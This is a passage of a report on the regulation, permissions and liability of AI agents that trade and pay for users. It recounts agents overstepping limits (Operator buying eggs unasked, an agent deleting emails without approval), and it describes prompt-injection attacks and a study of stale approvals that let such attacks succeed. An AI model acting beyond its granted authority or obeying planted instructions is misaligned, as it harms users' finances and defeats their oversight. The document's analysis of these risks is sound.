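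In January 2026, FINRA published *Emerging Trend in GenAI* by Greg Ruppert, its chief regulatory operations officer. The paper describes six types of agent that firms are beginning to explore, including trade execution agents, which analyze markets, generate strategies and make trades with varying levels of human oversight. Ruppert notes that agents lack human employees' tacit knowledge and may lack the predictability that traditional supervision assumes. The paper records observations and, according to its disclaimer, creates no new requirements or new interpretations of existing ones.

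FINRA's 2027 report, published on December 7, 2026, goes further in its suggestions. According to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, the suggested safeguards for agents include narrow access to systems, detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. The report also suggests keeping agents out of systems for trading, payments and account changes. Almazora adds that a quarter of member firms have told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

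That last safeguard, read literally, would rule out the trade execution agents in Ruppert's paper, but it is a suggested practice, not a ban. It also seems to concern agents that firms use themselves, which leaves open what a broker owes a customer who brings an agent from elsewhere.

### Robinhood's disclaimer and the letter to the SEC

When Robinhood opened its platform to outside agents in May, it told customers that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" them. In August a spokesperson told Adoni that customers are "solely responsible" for how the agents are built and what they do. The company also maintains that hosting an agent is not financial advice.

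Eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, questioned this arrangement in a letter to SEC chairman Paul Atkins (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading*, 2026). The letter, dated June 23, closely paraphrases Robinhood's disclaimer without naming the company (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). In the sixth of 13 questions, the members ask whether a customer's use of an outside agent would "alter, limit, or absolve" a broker of its obligations. They also ask whether the SEC approved agentic trading in advance, whether it has required safeguards such as order-size limits and transaction logs, and when an agent's developer would have to register.

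The lawmakers asked for answers by July 31. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that no public reply had appeared by August 13, and there was still none by early December. The SEC may have replied privately. The post also notes that agencies often answer letters from the minority party late or not at all, because such letters can't compel a response.

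Other SEC statements only partly answer the lawmakers. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, a speech giving his personal view, Atkins (2026) said that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy. In October the SEC's director of investment management told advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). The SEC's examiners also plan new reviews of brokers under Regulation Best Interest, according to *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026). Atkins's principle covers a broker that builds its own agent. But as elmerdata.ai observes, it is unclear who "deployed" the tool when a broker supplies the account, another company supplies the agent and the customer connects the two.

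A broker still has many of its usual duties when a customer's outside agent decides what to trade. It has to keep records of the orders and seek the best price reasonably available. Brokers that send orders directly to an exchange also need automatic controls to block orders that exceed preset credit limits or are obviously mistaken. The dispute is mainly about whether two other rules apply. Regulation Best Interest applies when a broker makes a recommendation, and Rule 3260 applies when the firm or its staff hold discretion. If neither applies, nobody at the broker has to check whether the agent's trades suit the customer or are excessive.

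The wording of these rules favors Robinhood. FINRA's ban on excessive trading covers accounts in which the firm "or his agent or employee" has discretion, and a customer's outside agent works for the customer, not the firm. FINRA never adopted its 2015 proposal on orders from third parties. Brokers have long carried out orders for customers who follow a newsletter, without judging the newsletter's quality. A broker may also know too little to judge an agent's trades, since it can't see the customer's savings elsewhere or every conversation with the agent. If the law made brokers responsible for all outside agents, some brokers would ban the agents, and customers might give agents their passwords instead.

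The lawmakers' side can point to how much Robinhood can see and control. In the same announcement where it disclaims monitoring, Robinhood promises that if a trade looks wrong, its support team can "review exactly what you asked the agent to do" and what the agent did. Robinhood also built the connection, decides which investments agents can trade, and generally earns more when they trade more. Christiana Aristidou, a lawyer whom Adoni interviewed, expects responsibility for agents to depend on who has capability, control and the ability to prevent harm. Federal securities law also voids contract terms that waive compliance with the law or with FINRA's rules, so Robinhood can't use a disclaimer to remove a duty it already has.

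But that law does not create new duties, and the ability to watch an agent does not oblige a broker to do so. Under the current wording, Robinhood is probably right that it doesn't have to approve an outside agent's trades or assess whether they suit the customer. Congress or the regulators could impose a narrower duty that avoids most of the practical objections. A broker could calculate turnover for each agentic account and warn the customer when it passes a level the customer chose, without knowing about the customer's other savings.

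### Agents inside the broker's app

Robinhood's position is harder to defend when the agent is built into its own app. Its *AI Agent Agreement*, the terms for employees who tested a pre-release version, calls the agent a "first-party experience". Another company supplies the language model, but Robinhood provides the tools, skills and interface. Robinhood also logs all prompts, outputs and actions, partly to monitor compliance.

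Under the same terms, Robinhood does not write or endorse the agent's responses, none of the responses are recommendations, and the tester is responsible for every trade. Customers' terms may differ. Robinhood's product page *Put institutional power to work* carries the disclaimer about "third-party AI agents", and Finder applies it to the built-in agents too.

A broker that selects the available models, equips the agent and runs it inside its own app would struggle to argue that it hasn't deployed a tool. The newsletter comparison also fails, because the broker is now in the position of the newsletter's publisher.

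If Robinhood is responsible for what a built-in agent does, the approval setting determines which rule is most relevant. With approvals on, the agent proposes a trade and waits for the customer's approval. Regulators decide whether a message is a recommendation based partly on whether it calls for action and how closely it is tailored to the customer. The agent's proposal could well qualify, in which case Regulation Best Interest would apply. With approvals off, the agent chooses and places the order itself, so Robinhood might be exercising discretion under Rule 3260. If so, a manager would have to approve each order in writing, which would be impractical because the testers' terms allow automations to run every minute.

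Robinhood's best reply is that the customer still sets the strategy. This reply is convincing when the instruction fixes the stock, the amount and the timing, but much less so when it only tells the agent to look for opportunities overnight. Rule 3260's exception for price and timing draws a similar line. The Husch Blackwell lawyers suggest on LexBlog that the SEC may decide who counts as the adviser case by case, through enforcement that could lead to years of litigation.

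### The British position

British regulators have not resolved the question either. In July 2026 the FCA published the Mills Review, which examines how AI will reshape financial services by 2030. The review discusses how AI agents could steer consumers' financial choices, but it does not refer directly to agentic trading, according to Adoni.

Existing British rules still apply. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm. The duty applies whether or not the firm made a recommendation, so a British broker would probably find it harder than an American one to rely on Robinhood's argument. It is less clear how much a firm would have to do about an agent that the customer chose and connected.

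Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that people cannot realistically review each action at the speed of agentic trading, Adoni reports. The Bank is considering kill switches, which shut an agent down, and circuit breakers, which pause trading. One of its concerns is that many agents could follow each other into the same trade. Of ten major brokers and platforms that let customers connect agents, nine allow Claude, so one model's mistake could affect many accounts. A kill switch could limit that damage, but it would not help a customer whose agent gradually puts everything into one company, because nothing would look urgent enough to stop.

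### Supervising agents outside finance

No broker supervises an agent that shops or answers mail. The nearest equivalent is the agent's provider, which can compare the actions of many users' agents. Suppose a new model starts buying annual rail passes. Each affected user sees one surprising purchase, but the provider can see that passes have risen overnight from one in 10,000 bookings to one in 50.

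Providers would need measures as simple as turnover in a brokerage account. For a shopping agent, a provider could track the share of purchases that users return or cancel, and for a mail agent, the number of messages sent to people the user has never written to. But these measures would miss a single disastrous message, just as turnover misses a single bad investment. Actions the user can't undo therefore need individual checks, similar to a brokerage manager's approval of each discretionary order, but software would have to do most of the checking before the agent acts.

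Privacy is a more serious problem here than in brokerage. A broker already needs its clients' trading records, but a provider that closely supervised a mail agent might have to read private messages. The provider could reduce the intrusion by counting how often the agent takes each type of action, and reading the messages only when the user complains or the counts look wrong.

The provider would also be judging its own product, so an outside auditor or a regulator would have to check its work. SEC examiners did this in 2021 with robo-advisers that were already supposed to be supervising themselves.

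## How scope, expiry and revocation are enforced in software

Software can block an action before the agent takes it only if the user's consent is in a form the software can check, such as a list of permitted payees or a cutoff date for payments, rather than an instruction like "Keep my travel costs down."

### OAuth, step by step

Many online services handle consent through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one service access to an account at another without sharing a password. According to South, Marro and colleagues' *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), a key requirement in OAuth's design was that access could continue while the user was away. MCP, the standard through which outside agents connect to Robinhood, requires the newer version, OAuth 2.1, according to Ibrahim and Li's *Overlaying Governance* (2026).

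Suppose the user in the travel example connects the agent to a bank account so it can pay for tickets. The agent's software sends the user to the bank's website with a request for certain scopes. In OAuth, a scope is a short label for one type of access, such as "read balance" or "send payments". The user logs in and sees a consent screen that names the software and describes the scopes. If the user approves, the bank sends a one-time code, which the software exchanges for an access token, a string of characters that represents the permission. The agent attaches the token to every request to the bank, and the bank checks that the token is still valid and covers that type of request.

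Access tokens usually expire quickly, often within an hour, so a stolen one soon becomes useless. Few users would log in again every hour, so the bank can also issue a refresh token, which the software exchanges for new access tokens without involving the user. The user's consent can therefore last for years even when each access token lasts only an hour.

A scope such as "send payments" covers a $40 train ticket, an $1,800 annual pass and a gift to a stranger, and the bank isn't told the user's purpose. The scope sets no total, so the tenth payment passes the same check as the first. The token's contents also stay fixed after the bank issues it, even if circumstances change. If the user's client closes its office, a human assistant who hears the news loses the authority to buy an annual pass, but the agent's token still permits the purchase.

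The bank could define narrower scopes, such as "pay railways". But it would have to anticipate every kind of payment a user might want to allow, and the consent screen would soon be too long to read.

### Credentials that name the agent

An agent often acts with the user's own access, so a service's records may not show whether the user or the agent placed an order. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, recommends tokens that identify both the user who delegated the authority and the agent using it. A bank could then set a lower limit for the agent's payments than for the user's.

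South and colleagues propose three tokens. One identifies the user, and another identifies the agent and may describe its abilities and weaknesses. The third is a delegation token, which the user signs digitally and which refers to the other two so that nobody can attach it to a different agent. It can state the agent's goal and limits, when the permission expires, and where a shop can check whether the user has revoked it. A user could issue one credential for work and another for personal errands, and a service could then refuse to let the personal agent use work documents.

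Someone still has to write the limits, and most people would rather write a sentence than a list of rules, so South and colleagues suggest having a language model turn the sentence into rules. In their example, a user allows an agent to edit the folders for "projectAlpha" but not any financial folders. The model produces a list that blocks a folder called "financials2023", and the user checks it. Ordinary software then enforces the list, so the folder stays blocked even if an attacker later deceives the agent.

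The translation is the weak point, because a model might not recognize a folder called "Q3 forecasts" as financial, and a user who skims the list might not notice the mistake. South and colleagues leave testing such translations to future work. They also consider plain-language instructions too unreliable to be the only control. They recommend basing permissions on resources, such as folders, accounts and tools, because software can list them. Tasks are harder to specify this way. A rule can give the travel agent access to a railway's booking system, but "what I need" doesn't correspond to any list of resources.

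### Payment mandates and running totals

Payments are easier to specify because each has an amount, a payee and a date. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure login.

Under AP2, the agent drafts a mandate, a digital statement of what it may buy and how it may pay. The user approves the draft on a trusted screen. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires this screen to run on ordinary code, without a language model, so that the agent can't alter what the user sees. If the user will be away at the time of purchase, the mandate is "open" and states conditions instead of a finished order. When the agent finds something that meets them, it signs a "closed" mandate for that one purchase. The shop and the payment companies check the closed mandate against the open one.

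A sample mandate in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lets an agent buy one pair of sneakers from one shop for up to $200, and expires after an hour. The specification recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. That suits the sneaker purchase but is awkward for standing discretion, where the task may have no end. However, a mandate can allow repeated payments, with a set frequency and a maximum number.

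AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent hidden instructions from misleading a language model. They therefore treat every agent as a potential attacker and rely on checks that run outside it. A deceived agent can still make a bad purchase, but only within the mandate.

How much protection this gives depends on which limits the mandate contains. Suppose the user allows purchases of up to $100 each, and the agent makes ten purchases of $90:

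10 × $90 = $900

Every purchase passes the check because the limit applies to each payment separately. AP2 calls this kind of limit an amount range. It also offers a budget, which limits the total. With a $300 budget, the first three purchases, totaling $270, would go through. The fourth would bring the total to $360, so the payment company would have to refuse it.

The budget applies per mandate rather than per user, so two $300 mandates allow $600 in total. It covers the mandate's whole life and does not reset monthly. A user who wants to cap the agent's payments at $300 a month would have to sign a new mandate each month, which is inconvenient but gives the user a regular chance to reconsider.

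A limit on total spending is harder to enforce than a limit on a single payment because the software has to keep track of earlier purchases. Suppose the agent has spent $200 of a $300 limit and submits two $90 purchases at once. If each check counts only the $200 already spent, both purchases pass and the total reaches $380. Zhou and Zhang describe a research system called Bounded Agents that tracks budgets across an agent's actions, but its guarantees depend on making one decision at a time. AP2 forbids agents from reusing an open mandate while an earlier purchase is pending. It allows payment companies to reject overlapping requests but doesn't require them to. A safer design would reserve the money before approving each purchase, as a hotel does when it places a hold on a guest's card.

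### Permissions that shrink when agents share work

The travel agent might hand the hotel search to another company's agent. The second agent should get less authority than the first, for example permission to book one hotel for up to $120 by Friday. Engineers call this narrowing "attenuation". AP2's current specification does not cover passing mandates between agents.

South describes two ways for one agent to pass a more restricted token to another. The first agent can request the new token from the service that issued its own. The service then has a record of every copy, which makes revocation simpler, but each request takes time. Alternatively, some kinds of token let the holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer, and no later holder can remove them. This is faster, but the issuer may have no record of how many copies exist.

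Neither method limits the total by itself. If an agent with a $300 budget gives three sub-agents $200 each, every sub-agent has less authority than the first agent, but together they can spend $600. To stay within the budget, the agent would have to give each one $100 or make all three draw on one shared total. Dividing the budget is simple, but the other sub-agents can't use money that one doesn't need. A shared total avoids this but has the same counting problem as the two $90 purchases.

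Ibrahim and Li propose checking conditions when the agent acts instead of fixing them all in a token. An employee could, for example, let an email agent read a mailbox only while it operates inside the company's network. Their system stores every delegation as a link between users, agents and resources. It follows the chain of links at each request, and the request fails if a link has expired. They prove that their additions leave an organization's existing access rules intact, and they measured how much the extra checks slow a system down. But every service has to consult the same set of links, which is much easier to arrange inside one company than among separate organizations such as a bank, a railway and three AI providers.

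### When the user tells the agent to stop

In agency law, revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. Notifying an AI agent may not stop the work, because the work may already be running somewhere else.

Suppose the travel agent asks a booking company in May to buy the annual pass as soon as its price drops below $1,800. On June 1 the user tells the agent to stop. The agent confirms, the provider shuts it down, and the bank revokes the agent's token. On June 3 the price drops below $1,800, and the booking company buys the pass using payment details it stored in May.

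Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why none of the three steps on June 1 was enough.

| Step | What it establishes | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The agent confirms cancellation | It received the request and may have tried to stop | Sub-agents' work and orders already prepared |
| The provider shuts the agent down | One program has ended | Scheduled jobs and tasks on other companies' computers |
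| The bank revokes the token | That token no longer works | Other tokens made from it and orders already accepted |

The booking company's agent might also be working for the user's spouse under a separate permission, so stopping everything connected with the agent would go too far. Zhu and Wang would let shared work continue only if the spouse's permission is sufficient on its own and the system has first recorded the switch to it.

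One revocation protocol begins with a recorded cutoff, after which nobody can issue new permissions under the old grant. Every service that could still carry out an action then blocks requests that depend on that grant. Each service also accounts for what it accepted before its block took effect, and the services compare records to find any messages still in transit. The protocol then classifies the authority as ended, not ended, or unknown. A service that doesn't respond counts as unknown, however long the user waits.

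In Zhu and Wang's tests, neither canceling the task nor the cutoff alone prevented an action that was already scheduled, but adding the block at the point of action did. The tests involved no real outside companies, and Zhu and Wang acknowledge that the protocol can't confirm a shutdown at a service that offers no way to check or block its pending work. Many ordinary shops may fall into that group. The protocol also doesn't reverse completed actions, such as the purchase of a pass on May 30.

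South calls revocation a largely unsolved problem. One partial remedy is a standard for sending security alerts between companies, so that they learn of revocations quickly. Another is to limit how many times an agent can use a permission. If the user allows five purchases of up to $100 each, the agent can spend at most $500, even if the revocation arrives a week late. This is less convenient for long-term work, but it doesn't require every company in the chain to cooperate, as long as the one that issued the permission counts the uses.

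### The study of consent that outlives its context

Old approvals can cause harm even if the user never tries to revoke them. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang et al., September 2026) examined how eight widely available coding agents stored a user's approvals, how closely a later action had to match an earlier one, and whether approvals lasted into new tasks and sessions. Some agents turned an approval into a reusable rule, while others relied on general settings or kept approvals only for the current conversation.

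Zhang and colleagues then measured how permissions built up over a series of harmless tasks under the rules of four agents with reusable approvals. They counted later actions that a new user would have had to approve but that no longer needed approval. Under the broadest rules, a single task removed the approval step from every such action in the sample. Under another agent's rules, the share reached 84 percent after 64 tasks, and under the two most precise rule sets it was 11 or 12 percent.

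A controlled test then measured whether old approvals made attacks more successful. It covered six model families and 508 cases, with malicious instructions planted in material the agent read. The models didn't generally attempt more harmful actions as approvals accumulated. But after 64 tasks, nearly all the harmful actions they attempted went ahead without a new request for the user's approval.

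Narrowing what each approval covered made attacks much less likely to succeed. In the four model families where old approvals clearly made a difference, attacks succeeded in 11 to 35 percent of cases when an approval covered a whole type of tool, about 2 to 12 percent when it covered a limited group of resources, and 1 to 4 percent when it covered one exact resource. No attacks succeeded when approvals expired with the task, but users then had to approve the same things again in every new task. In the other two families, the success rate stayed at or near zero throughout.

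In live tests of three of the agents on 55 cases, old approvals raised the attack success rate by an average of 24.9 percentage points. The increase was smallest for the agent with the most precise matching.

These figures probably overstate how much asking users for approval again would protect them in practice. In the controlled test, an attack counted as successful only if the agent acted without asking again, so any new request for approval counted as protection. But most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command when the agent asked.

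Even exact matching sometimes fails, because a stored approval records what the user allowed but not the circumstances. Zhang and colleagues suggest also storing the relevant circumstances and asking again when those change, but leave open which ones to store. For the travel agent, an approval to buy train tickets could include the client's name and the contract's end date. Storing every circumstance would be useless, because something always changes and the agent would keep asking.

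### Authority that depends on evidence

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes letting an agent's authority change continuously. The user sets a ceiling, and the agent's actual authority varies below it according to the current evidence that the agent is safe to use. That evidence must be valid and apply to present conditions. If a trading agent passed its tests in a calm market, those tests may not apply on the day of a crash. The system could then cut the agent's trading limits, require approval for each trade, or allow it only to make recommendations. If better evidence arrives, the agent can regain authority up to the ceiling.

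Each change in authority gets a new version number, so the system can catch queued actions that were approved under an earlier version. In Shajari's example, the system approves an order under version 41 and queues it. Before the order goes out, new evidence leads to a lower trading limit for the agent, and the version becomes 42. The final checkpoint rejects the old order, and the agent has to apply again under the new limit. A system that checked only when the order entered the queue would have sent it.

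Shajari tested the design with a simulated broker, so the results show that the software can follow its rules but not that the rules would prevent losses. The user or provider also has to decide what counts as evidence, and a good record is weaker evidence than it looks. If an agent makes 100 purchases without an error, and each carries the same independent risk, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 at the same confidence level would take about 3,000 purchases without an error. Even then, a record of buying $40 tickets would reveal little about how the agent chooses an $1,800 pass.

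Good results can also be luck. The Reddit user's ChatGPT portfolio beat the market at first and then fell far behind, so a rule that raised the agent's spending limit after good returns might have given it more money shortly before the losses.

The case for automatically reducing an agent's authority is much stronger than the case for automatically expanding it, because a mistake on the cautious side usually harms the user less. Reductions need some exceptions, since an agent that can't trade at all can't sell a risky investment it already holds. Automatic increases are easiest to defend when they restore authority that the user had knowingly granted before. Only the user should be able to raise the agent's maximum authority. Otherwise, an agent with a long enough run of small successes could end up with powers that nobody agreed to.

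### What software can check and what needs judgment

AP2's documentation gives the example of a user who asks for two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can check the number of tickets, the price, the payee and the date. "Near the main stage" is harder to check, but the agent could turn it into a list of seating areas for the user to approve. After that, ordinary code can enforce the whole request.

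No mandate can show whether the user still wants to go. If a friend who was coming along falls ill, two tickets in the right seats at $900 would satisfy every condition but could still be a waste of money. Similarly, after the client's office closes, the travel agent could buy a $40 ticket to the client's city from the right railway, within budget and before the expiry date, even though the user has no reason to make the trip.

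A user can turn some of these questions into conditions that software can check. For example, the user could let the agent buy a ticket only if the calendar shows a meeting with the client that day. This rule would stop purchases after the closure if someone deleted the meetings, but it would also block a ticket for an urgent visit that nobody had put in the calendar. Each such condition is a rough substitute for judgment, and an agent with too many of them would have to ask about almost everything.

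A second model can also judge whether an action serves the user's purpose. Zhou and Zhang describe Task Shield, which checks whether each step contributes to the user's task. They note that this tests relevance and doesn't grant any authority. A provider should therefore let the second model block a purchase that looks pointless, but never approve one that the mandate forbids. The model will sometimes be wrong, and an attacker may deceive it, but its mistakes then can't take the agent beyond limits the user has already set.

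Messages require more judgment than payments. Software can restrict whom an agent writes to and how often. Some systems also attach labels to data, so that an agent could read a letter from the user's doctor but not send its contents to anyone else. This works only if the labels are right and carry over to every summary the agent writes. Software has no comparable way to check whether a reply to a colleague is tactful, or whether the user would want to send it.

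All of these controls also require the agent to go through a system that applies them. South warns that an agent that uses a web browser like a person, clicking buttons and filling in forms, bypasses the permissions built into services' official connections. Such an agent looks like the user to the railway's website. If the user has saved a card there, the agent may be able to buy the annual pass even if its token or mandate doesn't allow it.

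## Who bears the loss when an agent goes too far

When an agent buys a rail pass that no mandate allowed, who bears the loss under American law depends on how the agent went wrong and how it paid.

### Overreach, bad judgment and manipulation

An agent overreaches when it acts outside the authority its user gave it. The agent in the travel example would overreach if it bought the $1,800 annual pass when the user had allowed only single tickets.

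An agent can also stay within its scope but judge badly. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a note by the American law firm Goodwin, describes an agent that books a connecting flight meeting every condition the user set. The connection leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs and recheck bags.

In the third kind of failure, an outsider manipulates the agent. The outsider might hide text on a web page claiming that every traveler must hold an annual pass, or instructing agents to send the payment to a thief.

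The wording of the grant often decides whether a purchase was overreach or bad judgment. An agent that buys a pass clearly exceeds a grant for "single tickets only", but under "book what I need" the user can complain only that the pass was a poor choice. A provider can therefore make fewer acts count as overreach by asking for a broader grant.

In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported that he had asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent that used a web browser, to find a cheap dozen eggs for delivery. Operator bought a dozen for $31.43, including fees, without asking him. The purchase would have been overreach at any price, because Fowler had asked the agent only to find eggs. OpenAI had also designed Operator to seek confirmation before placing an order.

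In February 2026 Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta, reported on X that an agent had deleted emails from her inbox. She had told it to recommend deletions and wait for approval, according to *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026). By Yue's account, the inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and it lost the instruction to wait. This was overreach too, but there was no payment for a bank to reverse. And because the agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program, there was no obvious company to bill for the loss.

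The table shows who is most likely to pay in the United States when an ordinary consumer's agent causes a loss.

| Failure | Debit card or bank transfer | Credit card | Trade by an outside agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach | User | User, or the merchant if the user wins a dispute | User |
| Bad judgment | User | User, or the merchant if the goods were not as agreed | User |
| Manipulation | Bank if a thief used stolen credentials, but probably the user if the agent itself paid the thief | Bank or merchant if a thief used the card, but unclear if the agent did | User |

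The table omits the agent's provider because payment law mainly governs the user, the bank and the merchant. A user who wants money from the provider needs a separate claim, usually for breach of contract or negligence. Goodwin considers this the main unresolved question and expects the answer to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. If the contract caps the provider's liability at a year's fees, a user who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 of the $1,800.

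### What "unauthorized" means for a bank account

Regulation E, the CFPB's rule on electronic transfers, protects consumers who pay by debit card or from a bank account. Under its *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorized only if a person other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit.

A transfer doesn't count as unauthorized, however, if the consumer gave the person who made it the "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of getting into the account, until the consumer notifies the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorized. Under the official commentary, a consumer is fully liable when someone such as a relative or co-worker exceeds the authority given. If a user lends a debit card to a brother for a $40 ticket and he spends $1,800, the bank owes nothing. The bank couldn't have known about the $40 limit,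 and the user chose to lend him the card.

It is unclear how this exception applies to software. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization, and an AI agent is neither. A user could argue that the exception doesn't apply because no "person" received the access device, but a transfer is unauthorized only if it comes from a "person other than the consumer". If the agent is only the user's tool, the user initiated the payment and has no claim. If the provider is the person behind the agent, the user gave the provider access to the account, so the exception applies and the user still bears the loss.

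The user's best argument is that the provider initiated the payment but never received an access device. The regulation defines an access device as something the consumer can use to initiate transfers, so a token that the bank issues only for the agent, and that the user can't operate, might not qualify. The user would still have to show that the agent lacked actual authority and that the purchase brought no benefit. Someone who traveled on the annual pass for six weeks couldn't show that it brought no benefit.

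Lawyers and bankers disagree about how settled the law is on who bears the loss. Goodwin thinks disputes between users and banks are "largely settled" in the banks' favor, whether the user gave the credentials to a human or an AI. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, says only that consumers "may be liable" for their agents' mistakes and calls the law's application uncertain. In November 2026 Chargeflow, a company that helps merchants with payment disputes, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents. Goodwin is probably right about a user who hands over a password, but the question is less settled when the agent has its own token.

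Regulation E offers users real help with only one kind of failure, manipulation. The official commentary treats a transfer as unauthorized if the person who initiated it got the access device from the consumer through fraud or robbery. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) pointed out that someone could argue from the regulation's plain words that a deceived consumer had still "furnished" the device. The CFPB rejects that reading in its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*.

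Regulation E protects a user who types a bank password into a fake AI agent. The user also has a good claim if a web page tricks a genuine agent into revealing the password and a thief uses it, because the thief has no authority to make payments. But if the page tricks the agent into sending the money itself, the payment comes from an agent the user chose to connect. The bank can compare this to a customer being scammed into sending money personally, which Regulation E generally doesn't cover. The user could lose $900 either way, but the bank would probably have to refund only the theft with the stolen password.

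The exception also means that a user withdrawing consent has to get notice to the bank, and the notice should identify the agent clearly enough for the bank to recognize its payments. Telling only the agent or its provider to stop doesn't protect the user against the bank.

### Banks' new terms

Banks are trying to settle by contract who bears the loss. Since November 24, 2026, Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* has told customers that requests from an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". Citibank went further that month with new terms that treat everything an authorized outside agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone hacks the agent, according to 송 (2026) in the Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*.

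The banks' worry is understandable. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that several large American banks had found AI agents inside customers' accounts, generally using the customers' own logins. Some agents seemed to act independently of their users' instructions, though this came from unnamed sources, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's actions. A bank that had to refund every such payment would be insuring software it didn't choose or test.

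But a bank can't use its terms to avoid Regulation E, because the federal statute behind it voids any agreement in which a consumer waives the statute's protections. If a thief hacks an agent and uses the customer's password, the transfer can still be unauthorized regardless of Citibank's terms. The new terms matter more where the law is unclear, such as when someone tricks an agent into making the payment itself. They may also discourage customers from making valid claims. *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that regulators are looking at whether banks' liability policies for agents are unfair.

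### Credit cards and the merchant's loss

Credit card users have two ways to recover money. The first, which debit card users also have, is to show that the charge was unauthorized. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier*, federal law then limits the cardholder's liability to $50, compared with up to $500 for a debit card reported reasonably soon, and card networks usually waive the $50. But Regulation Z, the federal rule for credit cards, treats a charge as authorized if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. An agent that overreaches with a card the user saved for it may well have apparent authority.

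The second way doesn't depend on authority. A cardholder can dispute a charge for goods or services that they didn't accept or that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed. The card company has to investigate, and it may withhold payment from the merchant in the meantime.

Neither ground fits most agents' mistakes well. The eggs that Operator ordered were ordinary eggs, and the airline in Goodwin's example supplied the flight it advertised. The user might say that they never accepted the annual pass, but that claim is much harder to make if the railway immediately delivered the pass to an agent that was allowed to receive tickets. Goodwin expects some users who simply regret a purchase to claim there was a delivery problem. If they succeed, the merchant usually bears the loss, and too many such disputes can lead its payment processor to penalize or drop it.

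The merchant is often the party least at fault. A railway that sells a pass at the listed price can't know that the user wanted single tickets. Davis Wright Tremaine expects merchants that can't prove authorization to use their existing fraud controls to block agents. Large merchants can instead negotiate contracts that make the agent's provider cover the loss, but small ones rarely have the bargaining power.

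The way an agent pays can therefore matter as much as what it buys. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents seeking lower costs may use newer payment systems, such as those based on cryptocurrency, that lack the card networks' protections. If a railway offered 2 percent off for such a payment, an agent told to keep costs down could save $36 on the annual pass and give up the right to dispute the $1,800 charge. Few users would have intended that trade, so a grant should specify the method of payment. Businesses have even less protection. Goodwin notes that a commercial payment generally binds the customer, even if nobody authorized it, when the bank follows an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith.

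### The right to undo an error

A user may also be able to cancel the purchase itself. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* lets an individual cancel over an error that an automated website gave them no chance to correct, provided they notify the company promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning what they received, and have not benefited from it.

Suppose a user personally orders 11 train tickets instead of one, and the railway's website charges the card without a confirmation page. The user can cancel after noticing the mistake, as long as they haven't used the tickets. A confirmation page showing "11 tickets" would normally rule this out.

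The rule doesn't help when the user's own agent orders the 11 tickets, and the agent may have clicked through the page that was meant to catch the mistake. A similar right for agents' errors would be easiest to defend where the merchant knew it was dealing with an agent and the goods were easy to resell. If the user canceled an agent's purchase of a concert ticket an hour before the show, the organizer would be left with an empty seat.

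### Losses on investments

Regulation E generally doesn't cover transfers made mainly to buy or sell securities, so an investor has to rely on other law. The investor's position then depends heavily on whether a fiduciary chose the trades.

Suppose a cautious client has $5,000, and an adviser with discretion puts $3,000 of it into one company, whose shares then fall by half. The client loses $1,500. If the adviser ignored the client's aversion to risk, the client can claim for breach of fiduciary duty, usually under state law. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that clients can use the federal Advisers Act only to cancel the contract and recover fees. One common measure of damages compares the account with a suitable one. If a suitable portfolio would have gained 4 percent, the client could claim $1,620, which is the $1,500 loss plus the $120 that the $3,000 would have earned.

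The adviser pays only for losses caused by careless or disloyal decisions, so a client whose sensible mix of funds falls by 20 percent in a crash has no claim. The SEC can also recover money for clients without any of them suing, as it did for Schwab's robo-advice customers.

A Robinhood customer whose outside agent makes the same trade has agreed to accept all the risk. Unless the broker had a duty that its disclaimer can't remove, the customer can seek compensation only from the agent's provider, whose own terms may leave little to claim. Two people can therefore give almost the same instruction and lose the same $1,500, but only the adviser's client has a strong claim. The difference makes some sense because the client pays the adviser to take responsibility, while the Robinhood customer may pay nothing for it. But a customer who sees a capable agent inside a broker's app may not realize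 that nobody has taken on an adviser's responsibility.

### Making providers pay for overreach

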